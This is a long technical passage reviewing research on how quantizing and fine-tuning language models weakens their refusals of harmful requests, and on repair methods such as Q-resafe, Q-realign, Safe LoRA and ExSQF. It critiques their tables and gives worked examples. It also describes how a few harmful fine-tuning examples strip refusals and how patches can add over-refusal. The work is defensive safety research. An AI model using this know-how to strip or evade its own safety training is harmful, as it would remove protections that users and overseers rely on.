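DPO normally pushes less on a pair once it is fixed, and it keeps the model near its reference. Chen and colleagues rely on this to preserve general ability, but they set β, which controls how strongly the model is held near the reference, to 0.01. In the DPO example from the first section, which used β = 1, the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.22, and the push on the pair fell to 40% of its initial strength. With β = 0.01, the same change in the two probabilities lowers the loss only to 0.686, and the push keeps 99% of its strength. A patch with this setting therefore keeps strengthening refusals that the model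 has already recovered, which makes a test for over-refusal more important.

### Pairs that teach the wrong thing

*Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used the labelling in step 1 before Q-resafe did, to make 4-bit models better at conversation. Its method, QDPO, took 50,000 prompts from a public set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and trained all the weights while simulating the rounding. Lee, Park and colleagues traced most of the damage to single flipped tokens, after which the quantized model's text diverges from the original's. When GPT-4 compared answers from a 4-bit Korean–English model and its 16-bit original, the 4-bit model lost 69% of the comparisons before the training and 40% after it. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share fell only from 50% to 46%.

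The QDPO study's only harmlessness score was 4.45 for the 16-bit model, 4.50 after plain rounding and 4.58 after QDPO. Rounding hadn't lowered the score, so the study didn't test whether QDPO can repair safety. A LoRA version cut the memory needed for training from 56 GB to 14 GB, but the finished model ran at 16 bits because the correction stayed in high precision. Q-resafe's rounding step avoids this problem.

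Lee and colleagues also prove that the full-precision answer is always at least as good as the quantized one. The proof is nearly circular, because it defines a good answer as one to which the full-precision model assigns a higher probability than the quantized model does. It also applies only to each model's single most likely answer, whereas Q-resafe samples its answers.

Some pairs will be useless or harmful. If both models refuse, training on the pair only replaces one refusal with another. If the quantized model refuses and the original complies, it trains the quantized model to comply. In Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, the two models got different verdicts on 101 prompts, and the full-precision model was the harmful one on 33 of them. Lee and colleagues saw a related effect in conversation, where QDPO scored worse when plain rounding had already produced a good answer. They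 suspect this happens because the training always rejects the quantized model's text.

Keeping only the prompts that the original model refuses and the quantized copy answers would avoid this. Chen and colleagues describe no such filter. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) takes an equivalent approach to low-bit models that have lost mathematical ability. It applies DPO with LoRA, pairs a correct answer with the quantized model's own incorrect one, and sets β to 1.

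### How many weights to update

In their main ablation, Chen and colleagues patched a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat with one pass through UltraChat, the collection of ordinary conversations, and varied the share of weights marked for updating. The recovered share below is measured against the full-precision model's attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3% on plain AdvBench requests.

| Share updated | ASR (%) | Recovered share | GPU-hours | MT-Bench score |
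|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 0.97 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.97 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2 | 0 | – | 6.4 |

The fall in compliance from 42.2% to 1.8% is much too large to be chance, since Kaya's random changes to the weights moved compliance by at most 7.3 points.

The table doesn't support the paper's case for the mask. Chen and colleagues write that the rise to 42.2% demonstrates the critical role of identifying safety-critical weights, but that figure, in the last row, is for the unpatched model. The top row shows the result without identification, where the program updates everything, and it has the lowest ASR. They introduced the mask to protect general ability, yet the MT-Bench score rises with the share updated. At 60% the patch still changes most of the model, so "only the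 most essential portion" overstates how selective it is.

The mask saves only time, and it is unclear why it saves even that. As written, the algorithm computes the full gradients for A and B and then discards part of them. It also has to compute the scores. Neither step takes less computation when the marked share is smaller.

A random mask would have been the obvious control. If updating a random 60% of the weights also gives an ASR of about 2%, SNIP adds nothing. The difference in results between updating 40% and 60% of the weights might then only reflect how many weights are trained.

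### Plain fine-tuning and full DPO

Chen and colleagues compared Q-resafe with two standard methods, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone and full DPO on the preference pairs without a mask. They ran each method for two passes over Alpaca on 4-bit copies made with LLM-QAT and QLoRA. The recovered shares assume that the copies started from the attack success rates in the paper's main comparison, 16.9% for LLM-QAT and 42.3% for QLoRA.

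| Copy | Repair | ASR (%) | Recovered share | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.4 | 0.27 | 8.4 |
| LLM-QAT | Full DPO | 1.5 | 0.93 | 9.6 |
| LLM-QAT | Q-resafe | 1.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| QLoRA | Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9 | 0.37 | 3.4 |
| QLoRA | Full DPO | 2.4 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| QLoRA | Q-resafe | 2.4 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

The rejected answers clearly matter, since training on the same preferred answers without them recovered only about a third of the loss. Full DPO and Q-resafe are equally good, since the 0.1-point gap between them is about half a request out of the 520 in AdvBench.

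Q-resafe is eight times as fast as full DPO on the LLM-QAT copy, but only about three times as fast on the QLoRA copy. LLM-QAT trains all the weights, so the larger speedup probably comes in large part from LoRA, which doesn't require a mask. An engineer with a few spare GPU-hours could run ordinary DPO with LoRA, round the result and expect about the same ASR.

### Refusals from ordinary conversations

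It's odd that the main ablation worked. Chen and colleagues describe their UltraChat data as purely benign, so very few of the preferred answers can have been refusals. The algorithm also computes the SNIP scores on the same prompts, so it marks the weights that matter for everyday answers. (The same holds if the scores came from Alpaca-cleaned, as the appendix suggests.) Yet the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 42.2% to 1.8%.

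The starting point may explain this. Its ASR of 42.2% and MT-Bench score of 6.4 match those of the QLoRA copy, which had lost refusals through fine-tuning as well as rounding. Rounding alone seems to do less damage. In the paper's appendix, NF4, the number format QLoRA uses, has an ASR of 23.9% before any patch, and *MOMAT* (2026) reports a rise of only 4.4 points on AdvBench for a quantized Llama-2 model of the same size. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model more compliant in general, and training it to answer like the original again might undo that even with no refusals in the training data. Repeating the patch on a copy that has only been rounded, once with ordinary prompts and once with harmful ones, would test this explanation.

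### From 8 bits to 2

Chen and colleagues also varied the precision of the Llama model, again with UltraChat data. The figures are ASRs in percent.

| Precision | Q-resafe | AWQ | LLM-QAT | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.6 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| 4-bit | 1.8 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 18.5 | 42.3 |
| 3-bit | 5.9 | 29.5 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 67.3 |
| 2-bit | 12.4 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 40.1 | 82.0 |

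The patch becomes less effective as the grid gets coarser. At 2 bits, it undid 85% of the damage if it started from the QLoRA copy and about 70% if it started from any of the others, but the starting copy isn't listed in the table. A 2-bit grid has only four levels, so the patch can't make small adjustments. Part of the remaining 12.4% may also reflect a generally weaker model, but the table has no quality scores to check this.

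The patch also worked on three formats in bitsandbytes, a popular library for loading models at low precision. It lowered the ASR from 19.2% to 5.2% for LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% for NF4 and from 35.2% to 6.0% for FP4, which uses 4-bit floating-point numbers. If these are Llama-2 copies, which the table doesn't state, the recovered shares are 0.74, 0.78 and 0.84. The patched rates are about three times the 1.8% in the main ablation, and the paper doesn't discuss why. The unpatched 19.2% for LLM.int8() looks high, because Al Hakim and colleagues found no loss of refusals with the same method on Llama-3.1-8B. They used a different model and other prompts, so the results don't directly conflict.

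### Gemma, and copies trained on bad data

The appendix reports results for Gemma-7B-Instruct and for models trained on the harmful and obedience sets described earlier. It also includes the control missing from the paper's main comparison, a full-precision model trained on the same examples. The table gives ASRs in percent, with ranges across the 4-bit AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA copies.

| Training data | Llama, full precision | Llama, 4-bit | Llama, Q-resafe | Gemma, full precision | Gemma, 4-bit | Gemma, Q-resafe |
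|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | – | – | 9.2 | – | – |
| Ordinary conversations | – | 16.9–42.5 | 1.8 | – | 20.7–39.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 obedience examples | 68.2 | 75.5–83.4 | 13.6 | 59.1 | 68.4–69.9 | 14.7 |
| 10 harmful examples | 50.0 | 71.2–85.3 | 13.5 | 42.3 | 52.9–61.3 | 10.4 |
| 100 harmful examples | 80.3 | 81.9–95.7 | 14.1 | 70.0 | 66.0–75.9 | 11.0 |

With ordinary data, the patch brought Gemma's ASR within a point of the original's, for a recovered share between 0.92 and 0.97 depending on the starting copy. The patched Gemma scored 6.75 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.25 for the full-precision model. The patched Llama also scored higher than its original, 7.14 to 6.65, though its AlpacaEval win rate was 1.7 points lower. A patch that only restored the original's behavior shouldn't outscore the original, so the training must have changed something else.

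The control confirms that the harmful examples caused most of the loss of safety. Ten of them raised full-precision Llama from 0.3% to 50.0%, an increase 58% to 70% as large as in the 4-bit copies. With 100 examples, the increase was 84% to 98% as large, and one 4-bit Gemma copy was safer than the full-precision model.

The patched rates of 10% to 15% look impressive next to these. But if Q-resafe follows its printed algorithm, it takes only the prompts from each data set and generates new answers, so it never trains on the harmful answers, while the other methods do. That is an advantage for someone with a contaminated data set, but it means the comparison mostly shows the effect of good versus bad training answers and reveals little about quantization.

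### Missing and conflicting details

The paper gives the LoRA rank as 2048 in its experimental section and as 128 in its appendix. For a square matrix of width 4,096, A and B at rank 2048 together hold 16.8 million numbers, as many as the matrix itself, so the correction wouldn't be low-rank. At rank 128 they hold a sixteenth as many. The two settings would need very different amounts of memory, and probably time, so the reported 1.2 GPU-hours is hard to interpret without knowing which one applies.

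The amount of training data is unclear too. UltraChat_200k holds about 200,000 conversations. To get through them in 1.2 GPU-hours, each GPU would have to process 46 a second, or 12 a second if the figure is elapsed time on the team's four A100 GPUs. Neither speed is believable for a model with 7 billion weights, especially with two answers to process per conversation. Chen and colleagues probably used a subset. If it was the ten conversations they used elsewhere, the training would have ended long before the first re-scoring at 1,000 updates. They report no experiment on how often to re-score.

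Gemma's file sizes seem to be copied from Llama's. The paper lists 17.1 GB for the full-precision model and 3.5 GB for the patched 4-bit copy, which should be about a quarter of the full-precision size, or 4.3 GB.

Both models were also fairly old when the paper appeared. Llama-2-7B-Chat came out in July 2023 and Gemma-7B-Instruct in February 2024. Kaya found little or no significant change in refusal in three newer small models at 8 bits, so a patch would have little or nothing to repair in those models at that precision.

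### Over-refusal and attacks

Chen and colleagues tested general usefulness but not over-refusal. Full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat already refuses nearly everything on AdvBench, so an ASR of 1.8% doesn't show whether a patched copy has recovered its original judgement or now refuses more harmless requests than the full-precision model does.

Even if the quantized model learned to imitate the original perfectly, it would also regain the original's over-refusal. In Kaya's study, full-precision Qwen2.5-3B wholly or partly refused 26.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and the 4-bit copy refused 6.4 percentage points fewer. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.083). If it is real, a patch trained on the original's answers would probably make the quantized model safer on other prompts but less useful on these.

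The evidence on attacks is also thin. The paper's tables report the decoding attack only for the version without training. The trained patch was tested mostly on plain AdvBench requests, some with a system prompt that demands obedience. Chen and colleagues checked their phrase-matching scores against a trained classifier, and the two agreed to within a percentage point (42.4% and 41.5% for a 4-bit copy), but they list this check only for unpatched models. The patched copies needed it more, because preference training that favors refusals can add refusal phrases without removing the harmful content.

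### The objection from the quantization side

Wee and colleagues add a safety term to the quantization objective and argue that repairing a model after quantization is fundamentally limited. They object that Q-resafe needs additional curated data, works only for weight-only, mixed-precision quantization, and loses the efficiency that makes post-training quantization (PTQ) attractive.

Q-resafe needs prompts but generates and labels the answers automatically, so "curated" is too strong a word for its data. The method proposed in the paper that uses that word needs only 128 samples of encyclopaedia text, but it also needs the pre-trained model from before safety training, which developers don't always release.

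The version of Q-resafe without training uses mixed precision, but the trained version rounds its correction, and its listed file size is that of an ordinary 4-bit model. Chen and colleagues include LLM.int8(), which uses 8-bit activations, but have no results with 4-bit activations, where rounding does far more damage. A patch trained with 16-bit activations might not work with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4).

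The patch takes 1.2 GPU-hours on top of the original quantization, while Wee and colleagues' entire procedure takes 26 minutes. Both need little compute compared with training a model. Wee and colleagues don't compare their method with Q-resafe, and they measure safety by accuracy on SafetyBench, which an abliterated model can pass. So they have shown that their method needs less compute, but not that it restores more refusals.

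### Repairing a model while quantizing it

No independent replication of Q-resafe appears to exist. The closest later method, *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), trains the quantizer's settings without changing the weights. It starts with a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning and repairs it during conversion to 8 bits.

They first train a simple linear classifier for each layer of the original, safety-trained model. From the layer's activations h, averaged over the tokens, it computes a number w·h + b, which is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The quantizer then adjusts its scaling factors and clipping limits, one layer at a time, to minimize

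- the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization, for harmless requests;
- λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), for harmful requests, where λ sets the strength of the safety term.

If a harmful request gives w·h + b = 3, the second term is 0.05λ and there is little to correct. If fine-tuning has moved that value to −1, the second term is 1.31λ, and the quantizer shifts the activations back towards the side where the original model refused.

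The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca mixed with harmful examples. With 5% harmful examples, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 40.4% after fine-tuning to 7.9% after the repair. With 20%, it fell from 51.0% to 11.0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by less than a point in both cases. The method worked even better on Gemma-2-9B (67.1% to 4.0%) and Qwen2.5-7B (60.4% to 5.8%).

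The repair took 1.4 GPU-hours on an A6000, or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer card. It used 7 GB of GPU memory because it handles one layer at a time. Fine-tuning with LoRA used 28 GB. The repair needs harmful requests but no answers to them. The classifiers take about ten minutes to train on an ordinary processor and work for any fine-tuned version of the same original model, so a developer could publish them with the model.

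The main tables compare the repaired 8-bit model with full-precision models, but not with an 8-bit model quantized without the safety term. That comparison would show whether quantization alone removes most of the harmful answers, which is unlikely. The tables also give no over-refusal rates. Harmless requests that look harmful probably fall close to the classifier's boundary, so they are most at risk of being refused.

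### Repairs for other kinds of damage

Some repairs need no training. *MOMAT* retrieves safety examples for each request from small, single-domain collections and uses them to guide the quantized model. This leaves the weights unchanged, though the device has to store and search the collections. Its tests include Llama-2-7B at W4A8, a setting that Q-resafe's experiments don't cover.

Quantization can also weaken trained behaviors other than refusal. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. At 3 bits, the models showed a measurable stereotype on 6% to 21% of the items where they had shown no bias at full precision, and they chose "unknown" 17.4% less often. The paper proposes brief fine-tuning on a small set of ambiguous prompts but leaves it as future work. There is no particular reason to expect that training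 only on refusals would restore the models' tendency to choose "unknown".

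## Fine-tuning a quantized model without losing refusal

A safety patch such as Q-resafe repairs a quantized model, but many users then fine-tune their 4-bit chat model for a task such as summarizing support calls. They usually use QLoRA, which trains a small correction BA on top of the frozen quantized weights Q. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) describes a toolkit that lets app developers train such corrections for Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion weights stored at 2 bits each.

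Researchers disagree about whether rounding, which can weaken refusal by itself, also makes the training more damaging.

### Harmless task data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, as it probably did in the QLoRA copy that Chen and colleagues trained on ordinary conversations. The training settings matter a lot, at least at full precision. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* tested Llama models trained on the instruction datasets Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and gradient steps cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%, as measured by keyword matching, without making the models worse at their tasks. The paper also proposes keeping a running average of the weights during training, which smooths out sudden jumps and keeps the model closer to its starting weights.

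Harmless training sometimes increases refusal. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. Some of that gain could be over-refusal, and ruling that out would take a test on harmless requests.

Individual training examples also differ in how much damage they do. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores each example for risk, sorts a data set into five groups of 1,000 by score, and trains a separate model on each group. The attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 settings. A QLoRA user could drop the riskiest examples before training, although the ranking may differ for a quantized model.

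### An initial shift and a distorted path

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) claims that quantized models lose safety during fine-tuning much more easily than full-precision ones. It proposes a remedy called Explicit-Safety Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning (ExSQF).

The paper attributes the extra damage to rounding error. Rounding first moves the model away from the safety-trained original before the user trains anything, which the paper calls the initial safety shift. The error then distorts the path of training. QLoRA computes every gradient at Q + BA, whereas full-precision LoRA computes it at W + BA, where W is the original weight matrix. Q and W differ by the rounding error, so the updates differ too, and the differences can add up.

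The task data may make this worse. Training corrects rounding errors that hurt the task, but if the data contain no harmful requests, the training loss doesn't penalize errors that weaken refusal. Calibration texts without harmful requests have the same problem.

Separating the two stages takes four measurements: the ASR of the full-precision model and of the quantized model, each before and after the same fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report three of these for Llama-2-7B-Chat, if their NF4 figure is for that model. The ASR was 0.3% at full precision, 23.9% after rounding to NF4, and 42.3% after QLoRA training on ordinary conversations. The initial shift was 23.6 points, and the training added 18.4. The missing figure is the full-precision model's ASR after training on the same conversations. If it were about 18.7%, the training would have raised ASR equally at both precisions, and there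 would be no sign of a distorted path. If it were 5%, about 14 of the 18.4 points would be due to the combination of rounding and training.

The initial shift is not always a loss, either, as Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B showed.

### Starting the correction from the rounding error

An ordinary LoRA correction starts at zero, so the model begins training with the full rounding error. ExSQF instead sets the starting value by combining the rounding error with what the paper calls a safety matrix projection. The abstract doesn't give the formula, but a natural reading is that ExSQF takes the rounding error, W − Q, keeps only the part in directions important for safety, and uses that as the starting value of BA.

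The four weights from the first section again form a 2×2 matrix, with 0.12 and −0.40 in the top row and 0.35 and 0.07 in the bottom row. Suppose the safety-relevant direction for this layer's output is (0.6, 0.8).

| Weight | 4-bit value | Rounding error to undo | Part along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.1143 | 0.0057 | 0.0055 |
| −0.40 | −0.4000 | 0 | 0.0062 |
| 0.35 | 0.3429 | 0.0071 | 0.0073 |
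| 0.07 | 0.0571 | 0.0129 | 0.0082 |

The last column is the outer product of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.0091, 0.0103), so a rank-1 correction can store it exactly. Storing the whole error would take rank 2. The correction also changes the −0.40, which rounding had left exact, because it restores the layer's output only along the chosen direction.

If the rounding errors in a layer's matrix of width 4,096 behave like independent random numbers, the best possible rank-8 correction removes less than 1% of the squared error. Such a correction can't undo the rounding in general, so it makes sense to use it on the part that affects refusal.

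*ProjQ* (2026) shapes the rounding error during quantization so that most of it falls in a small subspace, where a later LoRA correction can absorb it and still have enough capacity for the task. The method is designed to preserve task performance, and its objective doesn't include refusal. Apple uses a related method on its server model. It moves the strongest components of each adapted matrix into a LoRA correction, then compresses the remainder to about 3.6 bits per weight. The model's MMLU score fell only from 80.0 to 79.2, but Apple doesn't publish refusal rates from before and after compression.

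After training, ExSQF runs a refinement step to correct the deviations in the optimization path. The abstract claims that ExSQF recovers safety better than any other method, including a full-precision baseline designed to preserve safety, and keeps task performance intact, but it gives no figures for either claim. Beating a full-precision baseline could also mean that the model now refuses too much.

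The method needs the original weights as a reference for computing the rounding error, so a user who has only the 4-bit file can't apply it. It also needs some source for the safety directions.

### Updates that harmful prompts never notice

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) similarly combines a safety-aware starting point with a constraint on the updates. It records the model's activations on prompts that trigger safety behavior and uses them to choose the starting correction. It then restricts training to a null space, the set of updates that leave a layer's output on harmful prompts unchanged.

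Suppose harmful requests produce the inputs (1, −1) to two weights, and training would change those weights by (0.02, 0), shifting the output on those requests by 0.02. Removing the part of the update along (1, −1) leaves (0.01, 0.01), which doesn't change the output on harmful requests. On an ordinary input of (1, 1), the output still shifts by 0.02, as the task requires. With thousands of weights and overlapping inputs, preserving refusal and learning the task will conflict more often.

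This approach needs harmful prompts but no separate reference model. It doesn't depend on the precision of the frozen weights, so it could be combined with QLoRA, although the safe starting point would already contain the rounding error.

### Projecting the update after training

*Safe LoRA* (2024) leaves the training alone and edits the finished correction. The method compares two full-precision models, the safety-trained one and the pre-trained one that came before it. For each layer it computes

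V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

V is the change that safety training made to the layer's weights. C is a projection that keeps the part of an update that lies in the directions V covers and removes the rest. If the cosine similarity between the correction BA and its projection C·BA is low, the program replaces BA with C·BA in that layer.

Suppose safety training moved one column of a weight matrix in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the program replaces any update whose cosine similarity with its projection onto that direction is below 0.8.

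| Update from fine-tuning | Projection | Cosine similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0) | (0.018, 0.024) | 0.60 | Replaced |
| (0.03, 0.05) | (0.035, 0.046) | 0.99 | Kept |
| (−0.06, −0.08) | (−0.06, −0.08) | 1.00 | Kept |

The last row shows a weakness in the method. The update reverses the safety training but passes the check perfectly, because the projection preserves movement along a safety direction whether it is forwards or backwards. The method relies on harmful updates lying mostly outside the safety directions.

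There is also a problem with the exact formula in a large layer. If V has full rank, as the difference between two trained square matrices usually does, it covers every direction and the projection changes nothing. The method's faster approximation avoids this:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the summed squares of V's entries. This version scales each direction by an amount that depends on how far safety training moved the weights along it. If V has strength 0.5 along (0.6, 0.8) and 0.05 along the perpendicular direction, the scaling factors are 0.50 and 0.005. The update (0.05, 0) then becomes about (0.009, 0.012), roughly a third of its original length. Some of the method's effect may therefore come from weakening the fine-tuning in the layers it edits.

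### The projection on a quantized model

Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, tested whether this still works when the frozen weights are quantized. The three-page paper presents initial experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ-quantized copy. Le trained both on 1,000 dialogue summarization examples mixed with 100 harmful examples. The projection matrices came from the full-precision models.

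The table also includes SPLoRA, which uses a distance measure to find the layers whose corrections look unsafe and prunes them. GPT-4 scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries, so higher is better.

| Model | Method | ASR (%) | Harmfulness | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | LoRA | 89.42 | 4.82 | 41.23 |
| Full precision | Safe LoRA | 0.19 | 1.01 | 45.20 |
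| Full precision | SPLoRA | 0.38 | 1.02 | 42.74 |
| GPTQ | LoRA | 83.65 | 4.80 | 44.39 |
| GPTQ | Safe LoRA | 0.19 | 1.03 | 44.07 |
| GPTQ | SPLoRA | 0 | 1.00 | 42.88 |

On the GPTQ copy, the projection cut the attack success rate from 83.65% to 0.19% and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.3 points. The percentages all fit a set of 520 requests, so 0.19% is one request. AdvBench has 520 requests, although Le names HarmBench as the source.

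Most of the initial damage came from the 100 harmful examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well the projection works when harmless data or rounding causes the damage. Le also doesn't report the GPTQ copy's ASR before training or an over-refusal rate.

The results also don't support ExSQF's claim that quantized models are more vulnerable. After the same training, the GPTQ copy answered 30 fewer of the 520 harmful requests than the full-precision model. Chen and colleagues did find quantized models more vulnerable, but the gap between their QLoRA and full-precision models shrank from 35 points after ten harmful examples to 15 after 100, the number Le used. Once training has removed most refusals at either precision, rounding can make little difference, so light training on harmless data would be a better test.

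Le suspects that safety directions computed from full-precision weights may not fit a heavily quantized model, and suggests recomputing them from the 4-bit weights converted back to floating point. The paper doesn't test this, and its results show no sign of a mismatch, since the projection left one harmful reply at both precisions.

SaLoRA constrains training by adding a fixed safety module to each layer while the LoRA correction trains, but it did much less against harmful data in another experiment. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that when 5% of the training data were harmful, ordinary LoRA left full-precision models with an attack success rate (ASR) of 94% to 96%. SaLoRA reduced it only to 84% for Llama and 88% for Qwen. It did better with harmless data, raising the Llama model's refusal rate to 99%.

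### What the projection needs, and what it can't repair

The projection needs no training or data, but it needs two reference models. *Safe LoRA* applies rank-8 corrections to only the query and value matrices in its experiments. In Llama-2-7B, these 64 matrices have about 1.1 billion weights, so the parts needed from both models take 4.3 GB at 16 bits. The computation is a few matrix multiplications per layer. The program can multiply C into B, so the edited correction still has rank 8 and the file doesn't grow.

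Many developers don't release the pre-trained version of their chat models. They could publish the matrices C instead, which would take about 2.1 GB for those 64 layers at 16 bits.

The projection edits only BA, not Q, so at best it returns the model to the quantized copy that the user started from. If that copy had already lost refusals through rounding, the projection can't restore them, and the user would need a patch like Q-resafe or a starting point like ExSQF's. If the refusals disappeared during an earlier round of LoRA training, the projection can still help, provided the correction is still in a separate file. If someone has already merged the correction into a full-precision model's weights, the method of Tan and colleagues, which restores refusals during quantization, is a better fit.

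A user without reference models can mix refusals into the task data, which requires no change to QLoRA. *Safe LoRA* includes this approach as a baseline, called SafeInstr, and cites evidence that safety can improve when 3% of the training examples are safety examples. The main open question is whether 3% is enough for a quantized model, which the four-way comparison above would also answer.

### Models built for two bits or fewer

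A developer can avoid the initial shift by training the model at low precision from the start. The best-known example uses ternary weights, which take only the values −1, 0 and 1 times a scale and so need log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits each.

Rounding a finished model this coarsely would ruin it. The table shows the four example weights rounded to BitNet's ternary grid, whose scale is the average absolute value of the weights, and to the four levels of Apple's 2-bit model (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times a scale). For simplicity, the Apple scale here is chosen so that the largest weight fits exactly.

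| Original weight | Ternary | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.235 | 0.133 |
| −0.40 | −0.235 | −0.400 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 0.35 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ternary model with 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens with rounding applied throughout. After ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, the researchers used DPO to improve both helpfulness and safety. They made two passes over two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and MagPie, with β set to 0.1.

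DPO changes ternary weights in jumps. In the example, the master weight 0.12 sits just above the rounding threshold of 0.1175. If DPO lowers it by 0.003, its ternary value drops from 0.235 to zero. A master weight of 0.35 would have to fall by two thirds before its ternary value changed. The learning rate was only 0.0000002, so DPO probably changed the ternary values only of weights already close to a threshold, and adjusted the scales slightly. That may be enough to teach refusals, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. They tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and conversation, and judged the effect of DPO on the model's style qualitatively.

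Microsoft's model card, *bitnet b1.58 2B 4T*, warns that the model may produce harmful content and advises against commercial or real-world use without further testing. It also directs anyone fine-tuning the model to a 16-bit master copy. Training that copy can change every weight, so a user could undo the safety training more thoroughly than with QLoRA.

Older tests of ternary models don't show whether fine-tuning preserves refusal. *Spectra* (2024) reports scores for ternary models on toxicity-related benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs, which measures stereotypes, and TruthfulQA, but those models were pre-trained and had not been taught to refuse.

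Apple trained its on-device model through the same stages at 2 bits as at 16, with fewer steps, then trained LoRA corrections to recover lost quality. The model's MMLU score fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple also included safety examples in the corrections for individual features and tested the models for safety with human graders and automatic scoring. But it doesn't publish a refusal rate at either precision, so the effect of 2-bit quantization on refusal is unknown.

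No study appears to have focused on safety training for ternary or 2-bit models. Running AdvBench and XSTest on BitNet would be an easy first step, since its weights are public and take only 0.4 GB. Measuring how much the low precision weakens safety would be harder, because it would require a full-precision model with the same architecture, data and DPO training, but the published versions of BitNet all come from the same ternary model.

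Apple's framework for app developers supplements the language model's refusals with separate guardrail models that screen inputs and outputs. An app's own LoRA correction can weaken those refusals, but it doesn't change the guardrail models.

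## Training models before release so that refusal survives compression

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what other people do to them. One user may convert the file to GGUF, another may quantize it with AWQ using encyclopaedia articles as calibration data, and a third may prune half the weights. Most of the repairs described so far depend on the user noticing that the model refuses less and knowing how to fix it. Hardening the model before release moves this work to the developer, who does it once.

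### Flat and sharp minima

Training adjusts the weights until the loss stops falling. At this point, called a minimum, any small change to the weights raises the loss. The minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if it rises slowly.

Suppose two training runs both end with a weight w from the first section at 0.07, and the loss is −log of the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. Near the minimum, the loss is 0.02 + 2000(w − 0.07)² in the first run and 0.02 + 20(w − 0.07)² in the second.

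| Stored weight | Sharp minimum: loss | Sharp minimum: chance of refusal | Flat minimum: loss | Flat minimum: chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0700 (full precision) | 0.020 | 98% | 0.020 | 98% |
| 0.0693 (8-bit) | 0.021 | 98% | 0.020 | 98% |
| 0.0571 (4-bit) | 0.351 | 70% | 0.023 | 98% |

A refusal test at full precision could not distinguish the two models. Ordinary training does not specifically favor the flat minimum either, because the loss is equally low and the slope is zero at both minima. The losses differ only when the weight moves away from the minimum. A shift of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.22 in the first run and 0.022 in the second.

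### Zeroth-order steps

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, look for flatter minima with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the slope of the loss from loss values alone. Ordinary training, also called first-order, computes the slope exactly by working backwards through the model. A zeroth-order step picks a random direction v, moves the weights θ a small distance β along it, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the two losses:

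slope estimate = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

The zeroth-order estimate reflects the loss near the current weights, which matters when the loss rises faster on one side of a minimum than on the other. Suppose it rises steeply to the left of 0.07, as in the first run above, and gently to the right, as in the second. The exact slope at 0.07 is zero, so ordinary training stops there. A zeroth-order step with β = 0.01 measures losses of 0.220 on the left and 0.022 on the right, which gives an estimated slope of −9.9. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the step moves the weight to 0.075. A later disturbance of −0.01 would then raise the loss to 0.07, compared with 0.22 without the step.

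That protects the weight against random noise, but not against this rounding. On the 4-bit grid, 0.075 still rounds to 0.057, so the loss is still 0.35. The weight would have to exceed 0.086 to round to the next value. Across billions of weights, rounding errors behave more like random noise, so a flatter neighborhood should help on average, but it can't guarantee a good result on any particular grid.

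### Ten steps after a hundred

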